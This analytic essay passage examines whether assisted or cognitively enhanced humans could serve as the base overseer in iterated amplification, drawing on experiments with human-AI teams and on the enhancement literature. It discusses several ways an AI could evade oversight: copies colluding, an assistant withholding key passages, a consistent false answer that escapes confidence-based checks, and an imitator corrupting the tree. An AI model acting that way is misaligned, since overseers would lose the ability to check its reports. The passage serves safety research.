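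### Where a model is a poor stand-in for a person

Swapping one model for another changes the base differently than swapping one person for another. Even a small language model has learned from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. It may know the standard strategy for the Towers of Hanoi and a good deal of graduate physics, but still read a list from the wrong end. An able person who doesn't know calculus has little knowledge but much better judgment about simple things. Experiments with models therefore provide little evidence about the argument from ∅, in which everything in the tree has to come from the base human.

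Ability isn't a single scale for models either. Kim and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.45 between a standard index of general capability and how well each model did as a single agent on their six benchmarks. If "stronger" is that ambiguous for models, a result about stronger models may not carry over to people with higher IQs or to people who know more.

People also make different kinds of mistakes from models. Someone who has understood that the last disk on the list is on top will probably not forget it at the next move, but may well lose concentration after the thousandth. A model doesn't tire, but its errors cluster around odd inputs, such as the move that took 18 rounds of voting. Inputs on which human copies tend to fail would probably be rarer and harder to find by sampling.

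Another difference is that a person can spend a day learning something new. The dispute over whether copies with one day each could reach general relativity depends on how much a newcomer can learn in that time and pass on. The models in these experiments mostly handled subtasks that required no learning, in calls far shorter than a day. The experiments are therefore better evidence about how to divide routine work than about whether short-lived copies can build a new science.

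The base human is supposed to provide good intentions as well as ability, and none of these benchmarks measures whether a tree remains corrigible. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that tiny steps could make AI safer, because each call sees little, has a narrow purpose and is easy to inspect, which also makes it harder for copies to collude. This may help against a malicious node, but it doesn't help with the savings plan that cancels the client's monthly statements, where each copy answered a narrow question honestly and no copy asked whether the client would object.

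## Assisted and cognitively enhanced humans at the base

Christiano's argument for the safety of amplification works by induction. If the current model is trying to help, and a person combines copies of it without adding anything harmful, then the combined system is also trying to help, and training can pass this on to the next model. The argument needs four things from the base human, H:

- H is corrigible.
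- H stays corrigible on every input that any copy will see.
- H's way of splitting questions never sets up a search that works against the user, as happened with the savings plan.
- A model can learn to imitate H from an amount of data that developers can afford.

None of these is about intelligence. A smarter H might let the tree do more and still make the scheme less safe, for example by being harder to test or copy. People have proposed improving on the humans available today by giving H an AI assistant or by raising H's own abilities through genetic, pharmacological or neural means.

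### A person with an assistant

Giving H an assistant, A, is one round of amplification without the training step, and what it adds depends on how A was produced. If A was produced by earlier rounds that began with H alone, the assisted person is only one step further in the same sequence, with the same limit Ω. An assistant that learned from the internet isn't bound by that limit, but it has whatever aims its training gave it, and the base is corrigible only if A is.

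Yudkowsky raised a similar circularity about the AI that would have to imitate people. He asked why developers who know how to make such a powerful AI trustworthy wouldn't use that method to align a powerful AI directly. One answer is that the first assistant can be much weaker than the system developers eventually want.

Zhu's FAQ on Christiano's agenda starts from a question-answering system that has learned from all of Wikipedia and can answer new questions about social life and the physical world. Developers limit how long it can think so that they can train it to be corrigible while it is too weak to do anything dangerous that they wouldn't recognise. Zhu writes that people should picture copies of an assistant like this one in the boxes of HCH, not humans. The assistant then has to be above the universality threshold. Zhu expects it to get details of people's values wrong, and considers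 this tolerable as long as it avoids major catastrophes, which are usually obvious.

H's ability still matters in this version, even though H never fills a node. The assistant may think only for as long as H can still recognise anything dangerous it does, so a more able H could safely start with a stronger assistant. The other premises apply to the assistant too, and its reactions to strange inputs may be unlike any person's.

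### Borrowing the skill of decomposition

An assistant could split problems for people who are less skilled at doing so. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, tested this with 30 programmers over 177 hours of work. Eleven were experts, including six olympiad medallists, and 19 were non-experts who could solve medium-level practice problems but rarely hard ones. The researchers chose 30 problems that GPT-4 had failed to solve and asked the programmers to repair its programs. In some cases, a model first split the program into smaller functions, each with its own description, without changing the program's output on the tests.

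The model learned from people's experience of making repairs. The researchers scored a split by adding up, over the time allowed, the share of tests the program passed at each moment. Suppose a program passes 40% of its tests until somebody fixes it and all of them afterwards. Over an hour, a split that leads to a fix after 20 minutes scores 0.4 × 20 + 1 × 40 = 48, while one that leads to a fix after 50 minutes scores 30.

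With the model's splits, non-experts fully repaired 63.3% of the programs instead of 30%, and experts repaired 90% instead of 56.7%. Non-experts with help did slightly better than experts without it, but both groups gained the same amount, so the gap between them stayed at 26.7 percentage points. Non-experts also worked about 3.3 times faster and experts 2.4 times faster, and the benefit was largest on the problems that took longest.

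The programmers couldn't tell in advance which splits would help. When they compared two splits without attempting the repair, they picked the better one 49.5% of the time, which is about chance. GPT-4 picked it 78.1% of the time after seeing a few examples of how people's repairs had gone. This casts doubt on the premise about harmful decompositions. If people can't see which split is useful, they may not see which one is dangerous either, and an assistant that proposes the splits would in effect make that choice for them. Tests exposed bad repairs in this experiment, but no such test exists for the savings plan. Wen and colleagues note that they didn't try programs with subtle errors that people tend to overlook.

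### Checking facts with an AI

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind researchers describe the aim of assistance as a well-designed team of a person and an AI that does better than either does alone. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues achieved this on a fact-checking task in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). They took 1,918 sentences from Google's Gemini models' replies to users, and careful human raters labeled each one accurate or inaccurate. An AI with a search engine then judged each sentence 50 times. Its rating was the majority verdict, and its confidence was the share of usable runs that agreed with that verdict.

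When the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the researchers used the majority verdict of crowd workers instead. On these 280 sentences, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the workers 71.3%.

| Who rated the sentences | Correct |
|---|---|
| One crowd worker | 75.1% |
| Majority of crowd workers | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with workers on the 280 doubtful sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with workers seeing the AI's evidence | 91.3% |
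| The same, with more practised workers and no assistance | 90.3% |

Only one of the nine forms of assistance the researchers tried significantly improved accuracy on the doubtful sentences. It showed workers the AI's search results and the passages it had selected, but not its reasoning or verdict. This raised the average worker's accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%, helping when the AI was right and doing no harm when it was wrong. Workers who also saw the reasoning and verdict were 84% to 86% accurate when the AI was right, but significantly less accurate than unassisted workers when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled.

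H may be able to benefit from an assistant without trusting it much. The system guaranteed that the quotations were word for word, and the workers drew their own conclusions. But the AI chose which passages to show, and a dishonest AI could leave out an important one.

Part of the gain from 89.3% to 91.3% probably came from practice, because the assisted workers rated later and could have taken part in the earlier experiments. By the last round, single workers without help were right 82.7% of the time. Evidence no longer helped them, and seeing the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence made them less accurate than no help at all. To support the premise that H behaves well on every input, developers would have to test H and the assistant as a pair, and the results could go out of date as H gains experience, even if the assistant doesn't change.

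The figures also imply that the AI made about 125 mistakes on sentences where its confidence was above 62%. No worker replaced those verdicts, and they account for about three quarters of the remaining errors in the best result. Confidence here means agreement between runs of one model, so a mistake that every run makes gets high confidence. An assistant that wanted to mislead its overseers could give the same false answer every time, and this system would never send that answer to a person to check.

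### When the assistant knows more than the person

Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers 48 two-option questions each on subjects they mostly didn't know: contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants saw GPT-4's answer to each question, knowing that such answers were usually right, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half of the participants also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check that particular answer.

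The group with research questions got 73% right and the other group 74%, which isn't a significant difference. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, so participants who accepted every answer would have done at least as well. Experience in law, medicine or invented languages made no significant difference either, though that is weak evidence about how real specialists would do.

Participants also became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong. Several said they had found nothing to contradict the AI and took this as support. Domain experts judged that only 39% of the research questions for the 12 answers GPT-4 got wrong were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. A base human who checks a helper this way would approve its mistakes more confidently than before the check. A more able H would probably find more contradictions,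 but Recchia and colleagues didn't compare experts with non-experts on the experts' own subjects.

Earlier results had looked better. In 2022 Bowman and colleagues found that people who talked to a language model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that, on factual questions, participants did best when they talked to the model least. That fits a simple strategy in which people answer the questions they know and trust the model on the rest. Suppose a person knows 30% of the answers, and the model is right on 75% of questions whether or not the person knows the answer. The strategy gets 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 82.5% right without the person judging any arguments. It does no better than the model alone once the model knows everything the person knows. Recchia and colleagues found no such pattern on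 a second task, answering questions about long stories.

A 2024 review of 106 experiments, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, found that combining people with AI usually gave better results than either alone when the people were better than the AI, but worse results than the AI alone when the AI was better. Amplification moves from the first situation to the second as the helpers improve, so these experiments are more encouraging about its early rounds than its later ones. However, they mostly tested one person judging one AI's answer, while H can also give parts of the checking to other copies.

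### What advocates of enhancement want

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (tsvibt) argues for making people much smarter in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*. He believes that handling the arrival of advanced AI will require solving philosophical problems that nobody alive can solve in time. He wants to create many people seven standard deviations above the mean in cognitive ability, which is an IQ of 205. He estimates that about one person in a trillion reaches that level, so probably nobody alive today does. In a 2026 post on funding for this research, he is less absolute, writing that more brainpower would give humanity a relatively better chance at alignment, "though maybe not a high chance."

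Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has also favoured augmenting people to do better alignment research. One critic in an online discussion called this OpenAI's plan of handing the problem to smarter AI researchers, "but worse". Another participant answered that the plans are quite different, because augmentation is a biological problem of making presumably well-meaning humans more intelligent, while OpenAI's plan requires making intelligent machines well-meaning.

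Benson-Tilsen uses "amplification" in his title to mean increasing a person's own ability, not Christiano's scheme, and his overview doesn't mention iterated amplification or HCH. The advocates of enhancement want enhanced people to do research themselves. Using them as overseers is a separate idea, and its merits have to be inferred from Christiano's scheme and the criticisms of it.

By Zhu's figures, replacing someone with an IQ of 160, whom developers could hire now, with someone at 205 would cut the thinking time needed by a factor of about 30,000. That is equivalent to four or five more levels in a tree where each copy asks ten questions. Enhancement would matter far more if there is a limit to what each person can work out, however long they think.

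### What is feasible in 2026

Benson-Tilsen puts most of his hope in parents choosing the genomes of their future children. Existing genetic scores explain a little over 12% of the variance in IQ, so the correlation between score and IQ is about √0.12, or 0.35. He rounds this down to a third. If someone could produce a genome scoring ten standard deviations above average, the expected gain would be about 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 IQ points. This estimate assumes the relationship holds far outside the range in which researchers measured it.

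Starting from an average genome, a 50-point gain gives an IQ of 150, which roughly one person in 2,300 already exceeds. Reaching 205 would require starting from a genome that would otherwise produce an IQ of 155. Recruiting a capable base human can therefore already match much of this method's projected gain. The main technical obstacle is that nobody fully knows how to give an engineered cell the right epigenomic state, the set of chemical marks that regulate its genes, so that it develops into a healthy child.

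He is less hopeful about methods for adults. Gene editing in adult brains might add two or three standard deviations at best, and delivering the editing tools to enough cells is difficult. Brain implants provide fewer than 10,000 connections, and he thinks a major effect would probably need more than a million. Current electrodes also kill more neurons than they record from. He dismisses existing cognitive drugs as too weak. Signalling molecules might one day return an adult brain to a more childlike capacity for learning, but in *SFF's HSEE grant round human intelligence amplification* (2026) he writes that no work he knows of is ambitious enough. According to *FAQ why not develop weak human intelligence amplification*, the more basic problem with modest methods is finding good reason to believe that they raise general intelligence at all.

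Funding for human enhancement is small so far. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on risks to humanity, planned to give it $2 million to $4 million in 2026. Replying to comments on *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen guessed that $200 million to $1 billion could plausibly produce a strong reproductive method of enhancement within five to ten years. A commenter on *New cause area human intelligence amplification* estimated that an enhanced child born today wouldn't be an active researcher for at least 20 to 25 years. On these estimates, the first enhanced adult overseers would arrive in the 2050s at the earliest.

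A reader of *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, who had spent a few years on the same research, thought germline engineering could do a lot but switched to AI alignment because they believed there wasn't time for even one generation before advanced AI. Benson-Tilsen doesn't think anyone should be confident that advanced AI will arrive that soon, and he also supports a pause in AI development.

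### Whether enhanced people would be corrigible

Enhancement can improve only what researchers can measure, which in practice is IQ. Benson-Tilsen's definition of intelligence leaves out kindness, conscientiousness and emotional regulation, and nobody has a test for corrigibility or resistance to a persuasive argument. So there is no reason to expect enhancement to directly support the premise that H is corrigible.

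Some readers of Benson-Tilsen's essays think the gap between intelligence and wisdom is the strongest objection to the whole project of cognitive enhancement. One pointed out that millions of people have very high IQs and almost none of them work on the risks of AI. Benson-Tilsen agreed that wisdom and strategic judgment depend on other, poorly understood traits. He thinks a higher IQ still helps people who have those traits a lot, but that it takes a lot of extra IQ to make up for lacking them.

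Writing as tsvibt (2025), he argued in *HIA and X-risk part 1* that enhancement would probably reduce the risk from AI on balance. In the second part he lists ways it could increase the risk, chiefly by producing more brilliant people who are drawn to building powerful AI. He assumes that everybody would have access, because restricting enhancement to good people seems infeasible and ethically fraught. Developers of a tree could select for character more easily, since they need only one or a few suitable people, but at first they would have few enhanced adults to choose from. If one person in 100 has the right character, there is an 82% chance that none of 20 enhanced adults would be suitable, while about 100,000 of ten million ordinary graduates would be.

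Enhancement might also change a person's values. Benson-Tilsen thinks this risk is much higher for brain emulation (simulating a scanned brain and then improving the simulation) than for other methods, which begin with a normal human brain. The structures below the cortex are especially important to what people value and harder to model accurately, so researchers might fill in the missing details with whatever seemed to work. He still worries that reprogramming adult brain cells could damage existing mental structures or cause mental illness.

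Enhancing adults raises a further problem that none of these writers mentions. Yudkowsky was willing to trust Christiano or the researcher Carl Shulman with "the keys to the universe", expecting them to hand the keys back later. That trust comes from years of watching how they behave, which would be weaker evidence about someone whose brain had since changed. Commenters who worry less reply that people don't seem to become crueller as they get smarter. That is reassuring about the normal range of ability, but nobody has seen how people behave beyond it.

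### Whether a model could learn from them

The remaining premise is that a model can learn to imitate H from a practical amount of data. Yudkowsky argued that imitating someone exactly takes more ability than outperforming them. For example, a Go program that beats Shuusaku, a famous nineteenth-century master, is easier to build than one whose games scholars could not tell from his. By this reasoning, accurately imitating even a person with an IQ of 90 requires a very powerful AI, and imitating an enhanced person as accurately would require a still more powerful and dangerous one.

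Christiano agreed that perfect imitation isn't plausible and said that his scheme doesn't depend on it. He expects the imitations to make many mistakes, and wants to ensure that being "a lot dumber" than the original doesn't make them unsafe. His reply addresses the safety worry better than the capability worry. If a model can copy people accurately only up to some level of ability, copying a more able person gains little, and developers may end up with roughly the model they could have trained from a clever graduate. An enhanced H could still help by judging answers instead of demonstrating them.

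If only a few people can supply examples, collecting enough of them is also a problem. In one of Yudkowsky's calculations, the tree exchanges a quadrillion messages, and an untrustworthy imitator could corrupt the result by attacking a billion of them. It could do this by shifting only one millionth of its predicted probability to the bad messages. Each comparison with a real day of a person's work would therefore lower the odds in the imitator's favour by only one part in a million. A million such days would lower the odds by a factor of about 2.7, and 14 million would lower them by a factor of about a million, which he thought necessary if there were a million imitators to choose from. With 100 enhanced people, collecting 14 million days of work would take more than 380 years.

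Yudkowsky wasn't sure of the calculation. Christiano's best guess was that, under plausible assumptions, a small fixed number of comparisons per bad imitator would be enough. Recent models also need far fewer examples to learn a narrow skill. Wen and colleagues used only five pairs of examples to teach GPT-4 to predict which ways of splitting a question would help people. That is some evidence that a model could quickly learn how an enhanced person splits questions, but it doesn't show that the model would also copy the person's good intentions on inputs nobody had tried.

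Because so few people would be enhanced, hardly anyone outside the tree could spot the errors that copies of H share. Developers would also have to repeat the slow search for attacks with each new H. If the testers were less able than H, they might not think of the arguments most likely to persuade H.

Most of these difficulties disappear if enhanced people write the manual and ordinary people, or models that imitate them, follow it. Other people can read, debate and test the manual before anybody relies on it, and the base still consists of people developers already know how to recruit in large numbers. This is also closer to what Benson-Tilsen and Yudkowsky have in mind, since working out which decompositions are safe is alignment research. However, the manual would leave out any judgment the enhanced people couldn't put into words.
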